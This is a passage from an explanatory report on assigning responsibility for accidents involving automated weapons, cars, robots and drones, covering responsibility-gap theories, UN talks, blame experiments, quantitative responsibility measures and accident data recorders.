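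Even so, no single group was responsible for everything that went wrong. The Royal Air Force looked after the Tornado's IFF, the US Army ran the Patriot, and a coalition headquarters managed the airspace. Blaming a group can also protect a senior official who knew about a problem and ignored it. But in the Kargu-2 case, the only firm attribution was to a group. The Panel held Turkey responsible for sending the drone to Libya in breach of the arms embargo, without needing to know who or what had chosen a target.

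### Several gaps or none

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems. These problems can have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones, so solving one may leave the others unsolved.

| Gap | What is missing | Patriot | Kargu-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
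| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame or punish | The crew followed their rules, and the public reports name no other culprit | Nobody has shown who launched the drone or whether a strike was wrongful |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own part | The crew could say why they fired, but hardly why the system had classified the Tornado as a missile | No operator is known to have explained the settings |
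| Public accountability | Institutions that explain their actions to the public | Britain published a summary; the Defense Science Board's full report is classified | Turkey gave the Panel no detailed answers about its arms transfers |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can act on it | The IFF problem was familiar from exercises but remained unsolved | STM endorsed human involvement, but the drone's users may control how much there is |

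This is more useful than asking whether there is a gap, because it shows what could be done. Publishing more of the Patriot investigation would improve public accountability, though it would not identify a culprit. A named official with the duty and budget to fix the IFF would have filled the gap in active responsibility before anyone died, which would have been much better than finding someone to blame afterwards. In the last two columns, most entries for the Patriot describe how people and institutions worked, while most of those for the Kargu-2 describe missing evidence.

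Daniel Tigard rejects the idea that responsibility can go missing in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). For Tigard, holding someone responsible includes demanding explanations, expecting repairs and changing future behaviour, as well as blaming and punishing. He argues that these practices are flexible enough to deal with new technology. People can apply them to designers and users, and may even respond to the machine itself by correcting or restricting it.

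Tigard's view fits the aftermath in Kuwait quite well. The British inquiry identified faults in several organisations and made 12 recommendations. The commander who reviewed its work added that a cockpit warning should come on whenever the IFF fails, and that every aircraft should test its IFF with a control authority after take-off. Neither inquiry blamed the crew, although blame often falls on the person nearest to an accident. Perhaps no responsibility was missing, since a serious accident can happen without a villain.

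But "several contributory factors" is an inadequate answer for a bereaved family asking why a familiar IFF problem remained unsolved. Presumably someone decided that other work mattered more, but neither public report identifies who. Flexible practices also help little in the Libyan case, because people cannot demand an explanation from an operator they cannot identify. The Kargu-2 case is therefore weak evidence for Sparrow and Matthias, but it doesn't support Tigard either. It shows that secrecy can prevent accountability even if someone was fully responsible.

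### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have long demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons, usually without defining it precisely. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
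- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires someone to approve every action. An automatic system can satisfy both if it reliably does what its designers and users have good reason to want and a suitable person is responsible for it. A person can also press the button without having meaningful control.

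In the Patriot case, the coalition's reasons obviously included not killing its own airmen. The system responded to the Tornado's descent and its missing IFF reply, but those facts did not reliably distinguish friendly aircraft from missiles, so it failed the tracking condition. It probably met the condition much better against ballistic missiles, where its record was far better.

Tracing is harder to judge. It requires one person to understand both the system's weaknesses and their own responsibility for what it does. The crew surely knew they would have to answer for firing, but their training had not prepared them for the system's weaknesses. Other people knew how badly the IFF performed but may not have thought of themselves as answerable for a shootdown. The public reports do not identify anyone who understood both. Meeting this standard is hard for a large military, where most people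 understand only their own part, and would probably require making someone responsible for how a weapon, its rules and the surrounding air traffic work together.

Whether the Kargu-2 met the tracking condition depends on how the operators used it. If a person chose each target and the drone only followed it, the condition could be met. If the drone chose the targets, it would have needed to tell fighters from civilians and recognise when someone was surrendering. Güleryüz described it as able to tell humans from animals and vehicles, which is much less than that. The tracing condition depends on what the person who launched the drone understood, so outsiders cannot assess it.

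### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. On 21 November 2026, its review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, largely because of opposition from the United States and Russia, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). An expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. For now, existing law determines who is responsible for these weapons.

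There is broad agreement that machines do not bear responsibility. CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, affirms that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It applies this to the weapon's whole life cycle, which would include the people who set a Patriot's classification criteria as well as those who fire it. The group agreed in 2022 that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 likewise stresses that the human role in using force is important for ensuring responsibility.

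On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final report by consensus. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The 2025 wording may therefore not match what states accepted.

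The main disagreement is over how much control a person needs to be responsible. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that accountability requires meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted states to keep the draft's paragraph on oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human could assess whether the weapon's use was lawful. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide what form human control takes. Turkey said the text's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

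A general requirement for human oversight would have changed little in Kuwait, where people already made the final decision. The draft's provisions on realistic testing, operator training and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily) address what went wrong there more directly. In Libya, the principle that people remain responsible would apply whether or not the Kargu-2 chose its own targets. But outsiders could apply it to a particular person only if the forces involved disclosed who had launched the drone and how they had configured it.

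## Experiments on how people divide blame between a person and a machine

Matthias and Sparrow feared that nobody would be responsible for harm done by a machine, while Madeleine Elish worries that people will blame the operator too quickly. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator of a complex automated system can similarly protect the technology by absorbing blame.

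Elish's evidence comes from well-known accidents and the news coverage of them. Psychologists have tested related ideas in experiments, mostly by giving people short written scenarios (vignettes) and asking who was to blame.

### Two accidents and two claims

In March 1979 the cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and an indirect one misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with a clogged filter.

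In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Another pushed the nose down, but the controls gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

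Elish claims that operators in such cases receive more blame than their control over the system warrants, and that this protects the system and the designers and managers who shaped it. The first claim could be true without the second, because people can judge a pilot too harshly and still blame the manufacturer as much as it deserves.

The two accidents are only modest evidence for either claim, because the operators did make serious mistakes and a headline about human error does not show how much blame would have been fair. Elish also discusses a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer, and Elish suggests that one reason is that the overdoses became public only after months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more at risk of being blamed in the first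 days after a highly publicised accident.

### When both drivers make the same mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), described a car with two drivers, each of which can be a person or a machine. The main driver controls the car, and the backup driver watches and steps in if the main driver makes a mistake. In one scenario, the main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, the backup driver does nothing and the pedestrian dies.

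Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, on scales from 0 to 100. The first of the five studies had 786 American participants. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the averages, which combine the two ratings.

| Main driver and backup | Main driver's score | Backup's score |
|---|---|---|
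| Person and person | 74 | 74 |
| Person and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

When a person and a machine shared control of a car and both made the same mistake, the person's blame score was about 20 points higher on average. The scores were nearly equal when only the backup driver was at fault. A backup machine that wrongly swerved into a pedestrian scored 84, and a person who did the same scored 87.

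These figures do not quite fit the idea of a crumple zone, because sharing control seems to have reduced the blame on the machine without adding to the blame on the person. A machine scored 11 to 15 points lower when it shared the car with a person than when it shared the car with another machine, but a person scored about the same alongside a machine as alongside another person. The second study found a similar pattern. A fully automated car scored 76 and one with a human backup scored 60, while the human backup scored 70, slightly less than a person driving an ordinary car.

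The effect also shrank in a more representative sample. In the fourth study, 375 people read realistic newspaper articles about such crashes and rated the person 11 points higher than the machine. In the fifth study, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the same kind of article, and the difference fell to less than 3 points. That difference is statistically reliable but may be too small to matter much in practice.

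### Blame without the ability to act

Two drivers who make the same mistake do not deserve equal blame if one had less chance of avoiding it. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take this into account. They gave each of 250 people one of five scenarios. In every scenario, a car that has driven itself successfully for a long time suddenly signals the driver to take over, the driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. The scenarios differed in whether the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming, and in how long any distraction had lasted.

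Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed them more than the attentive driver. Their ratings of a driver's ability had no detectable effect on the blame they assigned. In the statistical model, blame was about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Neither the car nor the manufacturer received more blame when the driver was less able to act.

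This experiment is one of the more direct tests of Elish's first claim, which it mostly supports. Some of the blame was reasonable, since a driver who reads the news at the wheel has chosen to become less able to respond. Daydreaming is a better test because people don't choose it in the same way. Participants still blamed daydreaming drivers about as much as those using the entertainment system.

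The wording of the question complicates this result. Participants rated how "responsible" each party was, which can mean either that the party had a duty or that it deserves blame. Many argued that the driver had accepted the job of supervising the car, and some referred to the manual. They may have been describing the driver's role without considering whether anyone could perform it. Beckers and colleagues had not told them about the research on vigilance, and 201 of the 250 participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car.

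Blaming passengers is harder to justify. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, *Not in Control, but Liable?* compared the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them controlled the vehicle, and the injury to a pedestrian was the same in each case. Participants held the occupants of the driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, even though the driverless taxi passenger lacked even the duty to maintain the car that an owner might have had.

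Vignettes can exaggerate this kind of blame, because people seldom give a zero to anyone they are asked to rate. In Awad and colleagues' second study, the occupant of a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian received a blame score of 33. When a person had been driving an ordinary car, the car or its manufacturer scored 36, although it had done nothing wrong either. The comparison with the taxi passenger is more convincing, since any reluctance to give a zero should affect both passengers' scores.

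### When blame moves to the machine

Other experiments suggest that people do consider who was in control. In 2019 the psychologists Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan asked 164 people about workplace accidents involving a person and a robot. The study used 18 hypothetical scenarios, according to Inverse, and participants divided blame among the worker, the robot and the surroundings, according to Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved*. Participants usually blamed the worker if the worker was operating the robot. If the robot was autonomous and the worker was only monitoring it, they usually blamed the robot, according to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous*.

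The press accounts may overstate this. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention*, a later paper, summarises the study as finding that participants blamed a robot more when they thought it was autonomous, but still less than they blamed the humans. In both versions, perceived autonomy moved some blame towards the robot, which makes it unlikely that people always blame the nearest person. The setting may explain why these results differ from those of Beckers and colleagues, since most people know that a driver has legal duties but are less familiar with the duties of someone who monitors a factory robot.

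*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that participants held the supervisor of a robot or AI system more responsible when the machine was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. But they blamed the other people and organisations connected with the machine more when it was autonomous.

People may also be harsher on machines. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier study in which participants judged a crash caused by automation more severely than an equally serious crash caused by a person. They assigned more blame to the automation and its designers, and thought the victims deserved more compensation. In another study it describes, participants judged a drone strike that might prevent a terrorist attack but would endanger a child. They held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling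 the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. Whether the person or the machine gets more blame therefore depends partly on which decision the researchers ask about.

### Measuring what the operator contributes

It would be easier to tell whether operators receive too much blame if there were a measure of what they contribute. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose one based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If $X$ has possible values $x$ with probabilities $p(x)$, its entropy is

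$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Let $Z$ be what the person and machine together end up doing, and $Y$ everything the machine contributed. Douer and Meyer define the person's responsibility as

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)},$$

where $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows $Y$. The result is 0 if the machine's part completely determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the machine.

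As an illustration, suppose that an alarm sounds half the time and that an operator decides whether to shut down a pump. The operator follows the alarm 95 percent of the time, whether it is sounding or silent. The operator therefore shuts the pump down half the time, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. For someone who knows whether the alarm sounded, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

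The operator's responsibility is 0.29/1, or 29 percent. This is well above 5 percent because nobody can predict from the alarm when the operator will go against it.

The score also depends on how often the alarm sounds. If it sounds only 10 percent of the time and the operator still follows it 95 percent of the time, the pump shuts down 14 percent of the time. $H(Z)$ is then about 0.58 bits, and the operator's responsibility rises to 49 percent. The operator follows the alarm as often as before, but about a third of the shutdowns now happen when the alarm is silent.

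Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that classifies targets and needs some human involvement before it fires. They assumed that the operator was rational, knew how reliable the machine was and had the same priorities as its designers. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility fell below 20 percent. The score was the same whether the weapon needed the operator's approval to fire or would fire unless the operator objected. This result is a useful warning about policies that merely require a human in the loop. But the model does not account for time, which matters a great deal to a Patriot crew with about a minute to decide.

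An operator with a low responsibility score can still be to blame. An operator who is supposed to check a gauge before every shutdown but always just follows the alarm scores 0 because they never did the checking. Someone who supervises a self-driving car and never intervenes also scores 0, whether they are watching the road or, like the Tempe operator, a television show.

A high score does not necessarily mean the operator performed well either, because the measure counts every departure from the alarm as a human contribution. In the first example, an operator who pressed the wrong button 5 percent of the time would also have scored 29 percent, the same as one who caught real errors 5 percent of the time.

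The measure is also an average over many occasions. Douer and Meyer want to help designers predict how much an operator will typically contribute, whereas the causal degree of responsibility in the drone example concerns one past event. An investigator could use their score to question whether a job gave the operator any real influence, but not to determine whether the operator was at fault on the day of the accident.

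### How users and observers judge that contribution

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the measure with what people did. Sixty students played factory inspectors who had to decide from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green light. The researchers varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart, and each student made 100 decisions with an accurate light and 100 with a less accurate one.

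| Student's best accuracy without the light | Accuracy of the light | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The predictions, which assume that people make the best possible use of the light, were fairly close except when students with the harder task had the accurate light. Those students relied on their own judgement far too often and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

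The students seem to have had a reasonable sense of their own contribution. On a seven-point scale, those with the harder task rated their contribution 4.3 with the less accurate light and 2.5 with the accurate one. Douer and Meyer also concluded that students judged another person's responsibility much as they judged their own. But Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of ratings before comparing them, and the questions were worded differently, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether people judge others more harshly.

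*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2020) compared users and observers more directly. Douer and Meyer put another 60 students into pairs, with one doing the inspection task while the other sat behind and watched. Users and observers gave similar overall assessments of the person's share of responsibility but explained bad outcomes differently. Users tended to blame the system more than their own limitations, while observers took too little account of what the system could do.

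Douer and Meyer connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character or ability and overlook their circumstances. In an earlier study of factory control rooms, they similarly found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the measure justified.

These results give Elish's first claim some support that headlines can't, because Douer and Meyer could compare people's judgements with a calculated contribution. They also suggest that operators' own accounts may err in the other direction. However, the inspection task involved no injury or punishment, and an operator who contributes little can still be at fault. The evidence probably best supports a narrower version of the claim, that observers often overlook how much a machine limited what its operator could do.

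### Whether the blame protects the manufacturer

Elish's second claim has less direct support. The best experimental evidence for it is that people blame a machine less when a person shares control. In the second study, Awad and colleagues asked some participants about the car and others about the company that made it, so the drop in blame was not just a reluctance to blame equipment. A manufacturer could apparently reduce its share of the blame by adding a human backup, even one who does little to make the car safer.

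In other settings, the drop was small or absent. Beckers and colleagues found that manufacturers received relatively little blame whatever the driver had been doing, so it is unclear whether the driver was shielding them. A lower blame rating also doesn't show that a company would face fewer lawsuits or weaker regulation. Elish notes that the Three Mile Island accident profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry, so the accident evidently affected the technology even though the operators were blamed.

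*Hiding Behind Machines* warns that operators could become scapegoats when technology fails, but it also considers whether people can escape punishment by delegating a task to an artificial agent. The outcome may depend on the person's position. A manager who decides to use the machine can blame it afterwards, while the worker who has to supervise it is more likely to be blamed.

Elish also describes how rules can protect manufacturers even when the people judging are unbiased. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If a poor handover then causes an accident, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot seems to have failed. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Someone who applied both rules conscientiously could therefore blame the pilot for a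 badly designed handover.

### Juries and investigators

Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient towards manufacturers when a driver and a car both make mistakes, and they suggest that federal safety standards may be needed to compensate. Their own figures make this less worrying. Converting the first study's scores for a machine and its human backup into shares of fault would give the person 56 percent and the machine 44, and the split in the representative sample would be about 51 to 49. The jury in Benavides assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver, but it knew that he had reached for a phone and that Tesla had repeatedly let him back into Autopilot, so the higher figure can't be attributed to bias.

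Unlike the participants in these experiments, jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and have to reach a verdict together. An expert might also explain to them how quickly attention fades, which Beckers and colleagues did not tell their participants. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew the crashes were hypothetical, and that emotional details and other people's opinions can affect how the public reacts to a real crash. Mock trials in which only some juries heard expert evidence on vigilance would be a much better guide to what courts will do.

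Hindsight is also a problem, because participants in these vignettes know about the crash before they assign blame. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in the 1970s showed that people who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. To measure this effect, researchers would also need a group who read about the same behaviour without a crash. In Awad and colleagues' first two studies, participants who rated the drivers' competence after reading about the accident gave lower ratings than those who did so beforehand, but the ratings of people and machines fell by similar amounts. Hindsight may therefore lower ratings of both without explaining why people blame drivers more than cars.

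Vignettes are an even weaker guide to how professional investigators assign blame, because investigators have training, recorded data and months to work. The boards that investigated the Nogales and Tempe crashes named the operator's failure as the probable cause, and prosecutors charged only the operator in Tempe. But the inquiries into the Patriot shootdown did not blame the crew. To find out whether investigators favour machines over operators, researchers would have to compare many accident reports with what each operator could have known and done at the time.

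## Recorders and accident reconstruction: what the data can show and who holds it

Unlike participants in vignette studies, who are told what happened, investigators have to work it out, and a growing share of their evidence is data the machine recorded. Sometimes the recorder didn't capture the one detail needed to tell the person's actions from the machine's. Even a good record is little help if the company that holds it can't find the important part or leaves it out of what it gives investigators.

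### What a record needs to contain

Each part of a record helps to tell apart two accounts of an accident that would otherwise look the same.

| Part of the record | Two accounts it can tell apart |
|---|---|
| Commands sent and received | The pilot never sent "stop", or the radio link lost it |
| Mode | The driver was steering, or the car was |
| Sensor input | The camera had a clear view of the pedestrian, or something blocked it |
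| The software's interpretation | The software took the pedestrian for a vehicle, or registered nothing |
| The software's output | The software never asked for braking, or the brakes did not respond |
| What the operator was shown | The driver ignored a warning, or the car never gave one |
| Synchronised clocks | The driver braked before the warning, or after it |

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a crash for which the vehicle's record is incomplete. On 3 March 2024 in Philadelphia, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, hit a stationary car at 72 mph, and two people died. In the last 0.2 seconds before impact, the software requested a collision warning, but the car does not record whether it carries out such requests. The driver may have received a warning too late to use it,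 or none at all.

The missing entry makes no difference in this crash, because the car covered the last 6.5 m before anyone could have reacted. The driver was also impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. But if the request had come three seconds earlier, a finding of system fault as well could have depended on that entry.

The Philadelphia car's data showed much more clearly how the software had interpreted the scene. The camera system detected no threat. The system that combines camera and radar data detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to brake. In a similar crash in San Antonio eight days earlier, a car of the same model recorded less, and one set of its data ended about five and a half minutes before impact. No federal rule specifies what driver-assistance systems must record, so the evidence can vary even between two cars of the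 same model.

When evidence comes from more than one device, the order of events can be unclear because the devices' clocks may not match. Suppose a pilot's remote control logs a "stop" command at 10:00:03 and the drone logs crossing a boundary at 10:00:04. If the two clocks could differ by two seconds, the pilot may have sent the command a second after the drone crossed. An investigator can often work out the difference from an event in both logs, such as the take-off command, provided the clocks haven't drifted since.

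An event data recorder saves data such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. A blank entry can mislead, since it may mean that nothing happened or that a sensor had stopped working. The rules for these recorders on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, therefore require the recorder to store a sensor failure as a failure.

Designers will still leave something out, because nobody can predict everything that might matter. Kacianka and colleagues want makers to be able to update the logging software separately from the rest of the machine. After the first broken vase, for example, the maker of the robot vacuum cleaner could start recording how hard the bumper was pushed back. This would help show what the robot hit, since a wall stops it, a vase gives way and a cat hardly resists. The new data would help explain later accidents, though not the first one.

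### Timestamps for automated lane keeping

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. They may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130. The regulation requires a "data storage system for automated driving", or DSSAD, which saves an entry with a time and, where appropriate, a reason when:

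- the driver switches the system on or off, or overrides it with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator
- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the system starts to bring the car to a stop because the driver has not taken over
- the car detects a collision or a serious failure.

This is a good record of which mode the car was in. After a crash like the one in Key Largo, it would show whether and when the driver had overridden the system, and which software version was running. Investigators must also be able to read the data from the car through a standard connection, even after a severe crash. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car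 keeps it.

The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) does not have to record what the sensors detected or how the software interpreted it. If a car stays in its lane and hits a stationary lorry, the entries may show only that the system was on and that a collision followed, not whether the radar missed the lorry or the software misclassified it as a bridge.

The entries give the time in whole seconds, so two entries marked five seconds apart could be from just over four to just under six seconds apart. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 m in a second. Whole seconds are precise enough for an ordinary request to take over, because the driver has at least ten seconds to respond. They would have been far too coarse for the Tempe crash, where the car first detected Elaine Herzberg less than six seconds before hitting her.

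The system's purpose helps explain these limits. A UNECE working party agreed that people could use the data to settle liability, but that this was not the main goal.

The draft global regulation that the UN sent to governments in July 2026 covers automated driving in general, where a list of mode changes explains much less. A driverless taxi may stay in one mode for the whole trip, so investigators mostly need to know why it acted as it did. TRL, a British transport research organisation, describes a wider role for the DSSAD in such vehicles. The DSSAD could show how the vehicle responded to other road users by recording the braking, lights and signals that the system controls. It could also show whether the vehicle followed the correct procedure when it had to stop safely.

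TRL treats the choice of which data to record as an open problem, particularly for near misses. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 160*, the UN group on recorders had another session planned for October 2026, so the details are probably still changing.

### The ethical black box

Robots in homes and workplaces have no equivalent of these road rules. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard based on the idea. The box can be a device or software, and it securely records the robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions.

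The name comes from robots with an "ethical governor", a module that checks possible actions against ethical rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that the box would record the governor's internal states and so let an investigator discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. That is realistic for a governor that follows explicit rules, because the record can show which rule it applied. But a neural network's internal states are long lists of numbers, and an investigator could have all of them and still not know the reason for the decision.

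*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a hypothetical care robot that should call for help if its elderly owner stops moving. A neighbour finds the owner collapsed on the floor and the robot wandering about. The robot may have failed to detect the fall, it may have detected the fall but been unable to call for help, or the owner may have switched the function off. Investigators could tell which happened from a record of what the robot detected, decided and tried to do, but not from a human witness's account.

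Winfield's team has tested the idea by staging accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore a powered frame that supports the arms. Other volunteers played witnesses, and a third group had to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then compared their accounts with the black box log.

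In an exoskeleton, the person and the machine move the same arm, so a record of the arm's position alone can't show which of them moved it. Suppose the movement required a turning force of 12 newton metres and the log shows that the motor supplied 9. The wearer must have supplied the other 3, unless someone or something else was pushing the arm. Without the motor's data, an investigator would have to rely on the wearer, who may not know how much of the force was theirs.

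In a staged accident, the organisers know what happened and can check the investigators' conclusions. But staged accidents are much easier to investigate than real ones, because the volunteers have no job or lawsuit to worry about and the people who built the recorder are happy to hand over the log. The exercise is therefore better evidence that investigators can use the log than that they will be able to get it.

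### Tracing a drone crash to its code

An ordinary drone log records things like position and speed, but not what the program was doing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *From Control Model to Program*, developed a tool called MAYDAY to fill this gap. It looks for mistakes in the code that implements the drone's control system, and it works in four steps:

1. Before the flight, MAYDAY uses a graph of how the control variables depend on one another. The desired speed, for instance, determines the desired acceleration. MAYDAY matches the graph to the program's code and adds logging to the relevant parts.
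2. After a crash, it works backwards through the flight log to find the controller that went wrong first. This is the one whose actual values first moved away from the desired values and stayed away, or whose desired values moved away from the mission.
3. It works out whether the bad value came from the sensor data, a control setting, a mission command or the calculation itself. If the recorded speed doesn't fit the recorded acceleration, for example, something corrupted the speed reading.
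4. It follows the bad value back through the program log and lists the blocks of code that handled it. A person then searches those blocks for the mistake.

The researchers tested MAYDAY on ten accidents caused by real bugs in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source drone program. They simulated the accidents because real ones would have been dangerous.

| Accidents | Mistake in the program | Lines of code left to inspect |
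|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Accepted any value for a control setting | 85–121 |
| 5–7 | Mishandled a speed, waypoint or altitude in the mission | 44–137 |
| 8–10 | Divided by zero | 22–94 |

The code that MAYDAY listed contained the mistake in all ten cases. MAYDAY left between 7 and 50 blocks of code to inspect, while a simpler method that used neither the control graph nor the program log left more than 4,000. Two standard bug-finding programs found none of the ten mistakes. On a real drone, the extra logging produced at most 1.3 gigabytes in half an hour and did not make the flight software miss its deadlines.

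In one of the accidents, a drone picks up a package and the operator raises a control setting so that it can keep up its speed with the extra weight. The drone flies straight without trouble, then makes a scheduled 90-degree turn, becomes unstable and crashes. The trouble had started more than 9,000 control cycles after the operator's command. Someone with only the ordinary log might never connect the crash to the command, or might blame the operator. MAYDAY's list led Kim and colleagues to the line of code where the program should have checked whether the new value was safe.

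Both the command and the missing check pass the but-for test. The operator was at fault only if a manual or training had given a safe range for the setting, but a program that accepts any value has a system fault either way. ArduPilot's developers replied that adding every check might make the program too big for some of the computers it runs on. That constraint is real, but it leaves operators responsible for knowing limits that the software could have enforced.

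Another accident shows why a record should include how the drone handled each command as well as the command itself. To film a site, the operator slows a drone to 15 cm per second, below the program's minimum of 20. The program accepts the command because it compares the minimum with the wrong variable, and then it rejects every instruction to speed up. The log shows one invalid request from the operator, followed by several correct ones that had no effect.

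MAYDAY is less suited to deciding between operator fault and system fault in general. It assumes that the logs are intact and the theory behind the controls is sound, and it does not deal with broken parts or false satellite signals. Because it searches only for bugs, it does not help explain a crash in which the pilot flew a working drone into a wall. Kim and colleagues present it as one tool among several.

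### When the controller has learned its behaviour

If a neural network steers the drone, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Yaacov and colleagues address this by ranking obstacles in the scene instead of examining the code. In *FIRA*, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues (2026) try to establish whether the network caused the accident.

FIRA is designed for drones whose onboard model keeps learning during the flight. If such a drone crashes and nobody can recover it, the latest version of the model is lost, and the version the maker tested is not the one that was flying. FIRA therefore sends the model's changes back during the flight along with other data, even over a poor connection. After a crash, it looks for a causal link between the model and the drone's other components.

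Huang and colleagues applied FIRA to 48 crashes, 12 for each of four kinds of mission. A model with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker can trigger, caused all of them. FIRA correctly attributed 46 of the 48 crashes (95.8 percent) to the model, but a tool that attributed every crash to the model would have scored 100 percent on the same cases. To use such a tool for assigning fault, investigators would also need to know how often it attributes a crash to the model when the cause was something else, such as a broken motor.

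FIRA weakens Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, which depends on machines that change their own rules during use. With a record of those changes, investigators can find out what the machine had learned by the time it crashed. They would still have to decide whether responsibility lies with the attacker who planted the flaw, the supplier who missed it or the company that chose to let a drone learn in flight.

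### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

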